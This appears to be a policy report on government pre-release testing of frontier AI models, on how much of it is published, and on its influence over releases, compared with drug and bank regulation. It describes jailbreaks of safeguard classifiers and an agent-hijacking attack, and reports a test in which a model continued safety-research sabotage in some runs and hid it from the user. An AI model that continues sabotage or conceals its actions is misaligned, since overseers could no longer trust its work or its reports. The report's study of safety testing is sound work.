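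Senator Ted Budd accepted that the National Security Agency should have a large role, and wanted it to work alongside CAISI. He asked the two officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His office worded the request more firmly in a press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). But Budd defended publication mainly as a way to help American companies compete, and he did not ask for the results of confidential tests on American models.

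CAISI published again on 17 July, three weeks after Budd's letter and 38 days after the Journal's report. NIST's web page, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), summarises CAISI's full 21-page report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The web page does not mention the pause. Budd's letter may have helped to end the pause, or officials may always have intended to exempt Chinese models from it.

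CAISI has resumed publishing reports, but only on Chinese models. Its last report on an American model appeared about 18 months before the pause. The public had already lost most of the regular reporting on frontier models when the institute stopped reporting on the models it tested under agreements, which drew much less attention than the pause. News coverage overstated the change when it presented the pause as the end of that reporting.

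The pause still showed that White House officials could stop CAISI's reports with an instruction, and they have since gained more control over the centre. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Kratsios. The commerce secretary had invited the two men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, so the people Budd asked to allow publication were already helping to run it.

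The government can remove even basic information it has published about the testing programme. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why.

### What readers could learn about six releases

Learning how a government tested a particular model often requires several sources. The developer's system card may contain little about the government's tests, as OpenAI's did for o1. Other details come from company blog posts, the testers' own papers and the press. The table below combines details from these sources on six releases.

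| Release | Government tester | Length of access | Version tested | Result made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | Unclear | A pre-release snapshot | AISI found no confirmed sabotage of safety research |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | AISI | Under a week before AISI published | A pre-release version, then a newer checkpoint | AISI found it better than earlier models at long cyberattacks |
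| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | AISI | Unclear | One without the final safeguards | OpenAI said it had fixed a safeguard problem, but AISI could not verify the final safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | CAISI | At most 18 days for the new safeguards | The old and new safeguards | Anthropic said CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | CAISI | Unclear | Unclear | No known CAISI report; OpenAI's chief executive mentioned "many changes" |
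| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | American testers, but not AISI | Unclear | Unclear | No known CAISI report |

Readers learned most about Claude Opus 4.5, because AISI's researchers described their method and its limits in detail. Another laboratory could build a similar test and run it on the released model, but it could not repeat AISI's exact test without the snapshot AISI tested.

AISI's findings about Claude Mythos Preview were harder to check because Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organisations. But because a public body had publicly reported the worrying result, readers had less reason to suspect exaggeration than if the claim had come only from Anthropic, which benefits from a reputation for powerful models.

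The most useful fact about the testing of GPT-5.5 was that AISI had not been able to check the final safeguards. Knowing this, customers could give less weight to the government test and more to OpenAI's own evidence. A system card that said only that AISI had tested the model would have given them the wrong impression.

Readers could learn CAISI's opinion of Claude Fable 5 only from Anthropic, and couldn't find out how many attacks the researchers tried or whether any worked. They knew even less about the government tests of GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5.1.

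Across these six releases, readers learned much more when the testers wrote their own account. Six cases are too few to prove a general rule, and AISI may prefer to write about tests that produced clear results. But the cases support having the testers publish at least a short statement whenever a developer mentions their work.

### Publishing part of a result

Testers have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can summarise a confidential report, publish it without the dangerous passages, delay publication until a flaw is fixed, or describe how they ran a test without revealing what they found.

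A public summary can give the main findings without including anything that would help an attacker. CAISI's web page on GLM-5.2 does this in a few paragraphs. It compares GLM-5.2's abilities with those of two named American models, and reports that the model's safeguards allowed help with hacking and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models did. CAISI also published the full report, so readers can check whether the summary is fair.

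If the full report stays secret, readers have to trust whoever wrote the summary. A tester has less reason than a developer to leave out bad news, but may still do so to protect its access to the next model. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the full report with the summary would let a court or legislative committee that later obtained the report confirm that nobody had changed it since. Until then, the fingerprint would not show whether the summary was accurate.

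Redaction starts with the full report and removes only what is dangerous or secret. Its main advantage over a summary is that readers can see that something is missing. METR went further in its work at Anthropic by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. California's SB 53 requires something similar from developers.

Officials can redact so much that a document becomes useless, as the White House did with the 132 pages it released about its testing framework. Redaction works well for a report on safeguards, because testers can delete the wording of a jailbreak and keep the number of hours they needed to find it. It works less well for a test based on secret intelligence, where even the subject of a question might reveal what the government knows.

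Delaying publication works best when the developer can repair the flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in less than three weeks. After that, publishing the technique Amazon's researchers had used would have helped attackers much less, and it would have let outside experts judge how serious the original flaw was.

A delay also needs a deadline, or a developer could prevent publication by never fixing the flaw. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing vulnerabilities more widely after a period such as 12 months. That delay may suit a flaw that is hard to repair, but it is too long to help most customers. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 about three months after Mythos 5, so a report published after a year could describe a model its users had already replaced.

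Delaying publication does little to reduce the danger from an open-weight model, because the developer cannot fix copies people have already downloaded. Testers might have to keep the details of a dangerous ability secret for years, and could tell the public about it only through a summary or redacted report.

Finally, testers can publish the conditions of a test: the model version, the dates, the number of tasks and attempts, and the tools the model could use. The report on Kimi K3 includes much of this. It says the testers ran the simulated attack ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. It also warns that the simulated network had no defenders.

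These facts would not help anyone break into a network, but they change what the results mean. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. A reader who saw only a success rate of 10% might think it was precise.

Publishing the test conditions, even without the results, would make exaggeration harder. If Anthropic's statement about CAISI had been followed by a note that the researchers spent two days on the safeguards and tried only 50 requests, readers would have taken "extraordinarily strong" less seriously. They would have found the phrase more convincing if the note had said that ten specialists spent two weeks trying to break the safeguards.

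| Method | Shows what the testers found | Shows how thorough they were | Shows what is missing | Lets outside experts check the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a confidential report | In outline | Only if the summary covers it | No | No |
| Redacted report | Mostly | Usually | Yes, if the testers label each cut | Partly |
| Full report after a delay | Yes, but late | Yes, but late | Little is missing by then | Yes, apart from questions still in use |
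| Conditions of the test only | No | Yes | Only that the results are missing | No |

Testers could combine these methods. At launch, they could publish the conditions and a short summary. After the developer had fixed any serious flaws, or after 90 days at most, they could add a report, leaving out any details that were still dangerous. Customers would get the most important information while deciding whether to use the model, and experts could check the report while the model was still in use.

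The first step would take little extra work, because AISI already writes down its tasks and scoring rules before a model arrives. Developers might object to an unflattering summary, but they have much less reason to object to a list of dates and versions once a model is on sale. CAISI could start by listing the models and dates for the more than 40 evaluations it has already completed. Even without results, the list would show how many of them concerned American models now on the market.

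## Whether findings change what is released

Even a complete list of tests would not show whether any result changed what a developer did. After a worrying finding, a developer might repair a safeguard, restrict who can use the model, postpone the launch or cancel it. Developers have described many repairs. In 2026 OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by 13 days after a request from the US government. No developer is publicly known to have cancelled a release because of something AISI or CAISI found.

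### Flaws that government testers found in 2025

The most detailed evidence of repairs comes from two blog posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken over the computer systems available to the agent and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking of the agent itself, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

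CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and used that access to learn how the system worked, but it found the flaws after the product was released. The case is good evidence that government testers can make a product safer, though it is not an example of a test changing a product before launch.

AISI's work with OpenAI comes closer to that. From May 2025, its testers attacked the safeguards that stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked them again. The two teams met roughly once a week until OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software, and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or retraining the classifiers. It did not say how long any of the repairs took, or whether it had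 fixed every vulnerability.

Anthropic's account lists five kinds of weakness that American and British testers found in its classifiers, some before release and some after, but gives no totals or repair times. One was a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests. The company redesigned its safeguards to remove the underlying weakness instead of just blocking that technique. It was still using another universal jailbreak to improve its safeguards when it published the account.

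It is hard to tell how dangerous these flaws were, because the testers had help that attackers would not get. OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts and let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The company says some of the failures would have been much harder for a real attacker to find. It also says that by the end of the work AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger, and that anyone developing a universal jailbreak would probably have set off enough warnings to get banned.

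All of this comes from the parties to the tests. Two weeks later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credited CAISI with "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. The AI Security Institute did the same. The companies and the testers benefit from examples in which a tester finds a flaw and the developer quickly fixes it, and neither company describes a finding that it disputed or chose not to fix. The repairs are probably real, since a company has little reason to invent a flaw that let attackers impersonate its customers, but outsiders can't tell how typical they are.

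Findings about a model's behaviour may be harder to act on, because changing a model's tendencies may require further training just as it is ready to launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarises AISI's tests of whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage AI safety research. AISI found no confirmed case of the model starting sabotage unprompted. When testers placed it in the middle of sabotage already under way, it actively continued in about 1% of runs, and in 76% of those runs it left the sabotage out of what it told the user. OpenAI's summary of these results mentions no change made in response.

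### If the tester still objects at the end

Because testing is voluntary, a developer can launch a model even if AISI or CAISI has found a serious danger. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can also do this once the government's 30 days run out. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, calls it "anybody's guess" what would happen if officials had not finished by then or still disagreed with the developer about a fix. The centre says developers could apparently override the objection but might face legal and financial retaliation.

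American officials can retaliate against a company in several ways, including by no longer buying its products. In February 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms against using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that no American business had received this label before. The label kept Anthropic's models out of the military and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, and the administration told every federal agency to stop using them. A federal judge later found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. The dispute did not concern a safety test, but it showed other developers how the government might respond if they refused its demands.

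Officials can also tell a company that they disapprove. In April 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Claude Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Officials cited security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power. The company replied that computing power was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, so its objection seems to have delayed or changed the expansion rather than prevented it. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic also cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. Officials published no test result to support either intervention.

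Britain has much less leverage over American companies, as AISI found when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Export controls are the strongest measure American officials have used. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Like the later 5.1 versions, they were one model with two sets of safeguards, and only trusted organisations got Mythos 5.

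Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, AISI, private groups and its own staff had already attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic said it had told the government about the launch several times and the government had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

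Amazon researchers then found a way around some of the safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials arranged to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

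Accounts of the next 24 hours conflict. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on Politico, reports that senior officials spent a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. David Sacks said that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it. Anthropic sources said the warning came unexpectedly, in a call at 1 p.m. on Friday that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models but no details of the threat.

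The commerce secretary's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to have a licence to supply either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, or face financial and other penalties, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees too. The company could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut down both models worldwide, including for Americans.

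The Commerce Department did not publish the letter or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the most likely basis is a 2018 law that lets the department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. The department regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of computer chips to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used one this broadly. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed these powers for models that people use over the internet.

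Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if officials cared most about who was using it. Officials lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

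The suspension changed the product. The classifier Anthropic trained to block Amazon's technique also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised officials earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, and quick notice of any serious jailbreak.

Whether the original flaw justified the suspension is disputed. Anthropic says every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Officials could answer that a gap in the safeguards matters more on a more dangerous model, because someone may find a way to widen it. One official did tell Axios that other models fell below the bar Mythos had set. To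 settle the dispute, testers would have to establish how far Amazon's technique could be extended, and no public report covers that.

Anthropic later reported that CAISI had a favourable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards, including the original ones as well as the new ones. If CAISI's researchers held that opinion before the launch, the government suspended a product its own specialists considered well protected. They may instead have formed it during the suspension, in which case it could have helped end the controls.

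Officials also gave several reasons for the suspension, and each implied a different condition for ending it. Sacks wanted the jailbreak fixed. An administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes concern about who could access the models. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had pushed for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic added about 50 organisations to the approved list for Mythos. A better classifier would satisfy Sacks but wouldn't strengthen the government's defences. When the controls ended, Lutnick said that the two sides had worked to ensure "alignment" with American interests, but that doesn't show which condition Anthropic had met.

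### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

Before the Anthropic dispute was over, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, Axios reported on 25 June. It was the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch. OpenAI had already shown officials what the model could do, and a source said they intervened because its abilities were "Mythos-like". In OpenAI's own tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

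The next day OpenAI released the model to about 20 (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*) organisations. It sent officials the names of customers and they gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The company called the arrangement voluntary, but said it should not become the "long-term default". On 8 July, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cited an Axios report that the White House had cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. General release followed on 9 July.

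In the system card, OpenAI presents the release as its own decision. An internal safety group made a recommendation, and the company then judged the safeguards good enough. OpenAI may also have waited until officials were satisfied and still made the final decision itself.

It is also unclear how long the request delayed the release. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers before the general launch, and Altman told employees at the start that he hoped to release the model a "couple of weeks later". If OpenAI would have done that testing anyway, the government mainly decided who could use the model in the meantime.

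### What prompted each change

Early government testing accounts for only some of these changes.

| Change | Information behind it | Government testing before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of ChatGPT Agent (2025) | CAISI's attack on the released product | No, though early access helped the testers |
| Stronger biological safeguards at OpenAI (2025) | AISI's repeated attacks | Yes, at least in part |
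| Redesign of Anthropic's safeguards (2025) | A universal jailbreak that government testers found | Possibly; Anthropic gives no date for the finding |
| Objection to wider Mythos access (April 2026) | Officials' worries about security and computing power | No known test result |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Amazon's report after the launch, and perhaps fears about foreign access | No |
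| New classifier for Fable 5 (June 2026) | Amazon's report | No, though CAISI tested the classifier |
| Restriction of GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | Officials' early look at the model's abilities | Early access played a part, but officials published no finding |

The government's most forceful intervention came from Amazon's tip about a model already on sale. Before the launch, government testers had either missed Amazon's technique, which would be a weakness in the tests, or seen something like it and not considered it serious. In the second case, officials would have set aside their testers' judgement once a powerful company complained.

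### Hidden influence or influence without standards

Public silence about the results of confidential testing is not evidence that it changes releases, because the public would see the same silence if most tests changed nothing. Supporters can still argue that governments have far more influence than the public sees. OpenAI and Anthropic described their 2025 repairs only after the work had gone on for months. A developer that dropped a dangerous feature after a private warning would have no reason to announce it, and a cancelled model would leave even less trace.

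Critics say the government has considerable influence over releases but no rules for using it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with "no consistent rules". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". Roytburg and Nolan, who quote both, add that without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour one company over another.

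Officials' treatment of the two companies gives this concern some support. They thought the companies' models had similar abilities, yet they gave Anthropic an order backed by penalties and OpenAI a request. The difference may be innocent, since GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale and OpenAI agreed to wait. Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon may also have played a part, though allies of the administration have denied it. A published standard would let outsiders check whether officials had applied the same test to both companies.

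The officials' best defence is that they had no process to follow. Trump had signed the executive order only ten days before the suspension, and the testing framework was not due until August. The officials had to respond quickly to a warning from one of the world's largest cloud companies. This excuses much of the confusion in June but far less of the secrecy since, because the framework now exists and the White House has withheld it.

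Each view fits part of the evidence. AISI and CAISI influence safeguards through their technical findings, and the public learns about some of the resulting fixes. White House and Commerce Department officials influence who gets a model and when, but nobody has shown that they base those decisions on what the testers find. The critics have the stronger case on releases in the United States.

This kind of pressure may lead other developers to offer more access, as Anthropic did after the suspension, so that they avoid a similar order. But it could also weaken the tests, because engineers have a reason to say less if they think a candid remark about a weakness could lead to export controls. Customers may react too. In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said that erratic intervention has a chilling effect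 on American AI, although he thought low prices did more to attract companies to Chinese models.

### Records that would settle the question

A few documents would show how far test results guide these decisions:

- **The testers' reports on Fable 5 from before 9 June.** These would show whether they had found Amazon's technique, how serious they thought it was, and whether any agency had objected to the launch.
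- **The Commerce Department's letter and its reasons for the decisions of 26 and 30 June.** If the new classifier persuaded officials to lift the controls, the file should contain test results from before 30 June. If it contains only notes of meetings about customer lists and future cooperation, the jailbreak was probably not the main issue.
- **A log of the "many changes" that Altman said OpenAI had made during its talks over GPT-5.6.** It would have to identify who asked for each change and which finding lay behind it.
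- **A register of flaws that government testers report to developers.** Each entry would give the severity, the dates of the report and the repair, and the launch date planned when testing began. Comparing planned and actual launch dates would reveal delays that nobody announced.

The register would need a common measure of severity. In their August letter, the senators who wanted a statute also asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger (Office of Senator Schiff (2026)). Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it.

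Anthropic would presumably give Amazon's technique a low score on the first point, since Anthropic says weaker models could do the same things. Officials might have scored it higher, which would have made the disagreement more specific. If officials published such scores for every jailbreak that led to a restriction, and for some that did not, outsiders could see whether similar findings led to similar decisions without learning how the jailbreaks worked.

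## What medicines, banking and aviation show about confidential review

Most of AI testers' full reports are still confidential, so outsiders can rarely compare what the testers found with what the public heard. Researchers and official investigators have made that comparison in medicines, banking and aviation, using files that regulators or companies normally kept private to check what doctors, investors and pilots knew at the time against what the files showed.

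Investigators usually open confidential review files after something has gone wrong, so these cases can't show how often confidential review fails. A bank that fixes its problems after a private warning is seldom investigated. The cases are better evidence of how failures happen and what publishing more would have changed.

### Antidepressants: what the regulator knew and doctors didn't

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works. The company registers the trials it intends to rely on and states in advance what it will measure and how it will analyse the results. After the trials, it gives the FDA the raw data, and FDA statisticians check the analysis. The company therefore can't pick a flattering result later and tell the FDA that this was what it had planned to measure.

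Doctors had no such protection. Begley, in *Antidepressants Beware the File Drawer Effect*, pointed out that no law required companies to publish the same studies. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) measured the effect in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. They took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article on each trial. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer.

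| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, compared with 38 of 74 (51%) in the FDA's files. Companies or journals had left 31% of the 74 trials unpublished. The 11 misleading articles each highlighted a favourable result that the trial had not been designed around, and nine of them omitted the planned result.

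When Turner and colleagues combined all the trials of each drug, every drug still beat a placebo, so the study doesn't show that the FDA was wrong to approve them. But the average benefit looked about a third larger in the journals, with an effect size of 0.41 compared with 0.31 in the FDA's data. (Researchers call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.) A doctor who relied on the journals would have overestimated the benefit when weighing it against side effects.

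The exaggeration could also lead researchers to make later trials too small, because the number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A standard two-group trial needs about 93 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.41, and about 163 per group to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.31. A researcher who trusted the journals and recruited 93 per group would have had only about a 56% chance of detecting the smaller effect.

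Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing studies or journals had rejected them. They also left out articles that covered several trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, found that only nine were completely unpublished, because many of the others had appeared in such combined articles. This weakens the claim that the trials had vanished, but the combined articles did little to show readers whether the drugs worked, since only 12% examined how well a drug did against a placebo.

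Confidentiality in drug review protects manufacturing secrets and expensive trial data that a competitor could use. But the FDA's own reviews weren't fully secret. Turner and colleagues found the reviews of the four newer drugs on the agency's website, and got the other eight from colleagues who had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. Determined researchers could learn what the trials had found, but most doctors relied on journals. Protect Democracy got far less when it used the same law to request the White House's AI testing framework.

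Reform had begun before the study appeared. KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials* reported that 12 journals had agreed to accept only trials that researchers had registered before starting. In 2007 Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act, which required companies to register most later-stage trials in a public database and to post results for approved drugs. The act also required the FDA to publish its reviews of new drugs soon after approving them.

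Publication seems to have improved since then. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* added 31 trials of newer antidepressants to the original 74. Journals had published 25 of the 52 trials without a positive result in this larger group, compared with 14 of 36 in the original study. If both studies classified the older trials in the same way, journals published 11 of the 16 such trials of newer drugs. That is too few trials to show that the law caused the improvement. The researchers also still needed the FDA's reviews to discover that some trials published as successes had failed by their own plans.

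AI developers are similarly free to choose which tests they describe in a system card, and a government tester may have less flattering results. The remedy that worked best for drugs was a public plan written before the test. This would also suit AISI, which already plans its tests in advance.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. Drug companies run the trials and the FDA checks them, whereas AISI and CAISI run their own tests on whatever the developer agrees to share. An antidepressant stays the same for decades, so a study published 20 years after its approval can still help patients, but a report on an AI model may be out of date within months. Finding that a pill did no better than a placebo also can't help anyone build a weapon, so the antidepressant case offers no reason to publish hazardous test results.

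### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open warnings

The case for secrecy is stronger in banking than in medicine. If examiners publicly criticised a bank, its customers might withdraw their money, and even a sound bank can fail if enough of them do so at once. American examiners therefore keep their ratings and criticisms confidential, and a bank may not reveal them without permission.

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited money with it. The bank put much of that money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, for a total of about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

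The Federal Reserve (2023), the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own conduct seven weeks later, along with more than two dozen confidential documents. The bank had 31 outstanding warnings from examiners when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The examiners had seen some of the trouble but were slow to act on it. According to the Federal Reserve, staff spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix how it managed risk, and the bank collapsed before they delivered it.

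The Federal Reserve lists all 31 warnings with their dates. Thirteen were about computer systems and data. Six, from November 2021, were about liquidity, the bank's ability to raise cash quickly. Only one was about how the bank modelled its exposure to interest rates, and examiners issued it in November 2022, less than four months before the collapse. They had noticed weaknesses in this area in three successive annual examinations, but had raised them only as advice.

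This list gives some support to a witness who told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors were "plenty assertive" about the wrong risks. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed a less assertive approach, which staff linked to pressure from above to reduce the burden on banks. Both explanations can be true, because examiners wrote many warnings but few about the risks that caused the bank to fail, and they didn't press hard enough on those few.

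Because supervision was confidential, the bank and its supervisors did not have to explain the delay. Investors could not ask why the six liquidity warnings were still open after 16 months. They also could not see that the Federal Reserve's headquarters had rated the San Francisco office's supervision of banks "strong" or "effective" every year since 2019. In 2022 headquarters praised the team responsible for Silicon Valley Bank for its "superior ability". Headquarters' checks on the examiners were confidential too, and headquarters also missed the problem. The same could happen with AISI and the NSA, whose overseers are also inside government.

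It is less certain that publishing the warnings would have saved the bank. Publication could have started the run earlier. It might also have had no effect, since the bank's public accounts already showed large losses on its securities and most depositors stayed until March 2023. A run before the bank tripled in size might have done less damage, but examiners had not issued most of the important warnings by then.

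The Federal Reserve (2023) said it released the documents in response to exceptional events, and the general rule did not change. Better Markets (2023), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wanted regulators to go further and publish key information from their assessments of the largest banks.

Anthropic has compared the METR staff in its offices to resident bank examiners, but the Federal Reserve's examiners had legal powers that METR lacks, and they still acted too late. The main argument for secrecy in banking is that announcing a bank's cash shortage can make the shortage worse. That argument applies poorly to AI, because announcing that a model is good at hacking does not make it better at hacking. The announcement could attract attackers, but testers can reduce that risk by leaving out the method.

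### The stress tests that regulators published

Bank regulators had already tried publishing results during a financial crisis. In early 2009, investors didn't know which American banks could survive a deeper recession. The government ran a stress test, which estimates how much a bank would lose if the economy did much worse than expected. In his speech *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, Federal Reserve chairman Bernanke (2009) said that more than 150 examiners and analysts had worked on the test for ten weeks. All 19 American-owned bank groups with assets above $100 billion had to take part.

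Examiners began with each bank's estimates of its losses and income, challenged them, and compared them with the examiners' models. They then checked whether the bank would still have enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, at the end of 2010. One requirement was that common shareholders' capital equal at least 4% of the bank's assets, weighted for risk. A bank with $100 billion of weighted assets that was expected to have $3 billion of such capital would have had to find another $1 billion.

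The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) reported results for each of 19 banks by name. In the worse of two scenarios, the banks would lose about $600 billion in total. Nine had enough capital, and ten were short by a total of $185 billion. Asset sales, other financial moves and better earnings had already cut that shortfall to $75 billion. The regulators had published their method two weeks earlier. They said they were departing from their usual confidentiality because openness would do more to reduce uncertainty. However, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which Congress had set up to oversee the bank rescue, noted that they released only the results from the worse scenario.

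Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2010), in *The information value of the stress test and bank opacity*, studied whether investors learned anything from the stress test. They compared each bank's share price around the main announcements with the price they would otherwise have expected. They found that investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short before the government announced the test. Those banks' shares had already dropped behind the others. But investors had not known how large the shortfalls would be.

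The shares of the ten weaker banks rose when the results came out, even though these banks had failed the test. *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) explains that the shortfalls may have been smaller than investors feared. After adjusting for what investors had expected, it found that banks with larger shortfalls did worse, as they would if the published figures gave investors new information.

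The researchers concluded that the test had helped to calm the panic. This is plausible but harder to establish than the movement in share prices, because the Treasury had also promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately. Morgan worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the system that ran the test. Studies of other stress tests have had mixed results, according to Heitz and Wheeler. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner found that the Federal Reserve's tests produce information, and noted that the usual method can miss it when good news for some banks offsets bad news for others.

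The Treasury's promise may have made publication safe. John Dugan, who regulated national banks as comptroller of the currency, considered the tests a success but opposed publishing such results routinely. The OCC's *Comptroller Dugan Calls 2009 Stress Tests a Great Success* quotes his view that naming the weak banks would have been "very risky" without public money ready to cover their shortfalls. Congress took the other side in 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act required annual stress tests of large banks and publication of the results.

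Silicon Valley Bank had not yet taken a stress test when it failed. It had grown large enough to require one in 2021, but the rules gave it until 2024. It might have passed anyway, because a test of losses doesn't necessarily show what happens when depositors withdraw their money. Bernanke had said that the 2009 stress test did not cover liquidity.

The published tests also show that regulators can name companies and publish their results while keeping the test secret. In 2016, according to Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?*, the Federal Reserve was still withholding its stress-test models, and it released each year's scenario only after banks could no longer rearrange their assets to suit it. AI testers could likewise keep their questions secret and publish a named model's results.

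For an AI model, the nearest equivalent of the Treasury's money is a repair, because testers can announce a weakness more safely once the developer has fixed it. The comparison is weaker on measurement. Regulators could add up the losses of 19 banks in dollars and compare them with a capital standard that investors already understood. AI testers have no agreed unit of danger, so customers would learn less from a published score than investors learned from a published shortfall.

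### The Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator without the full picture

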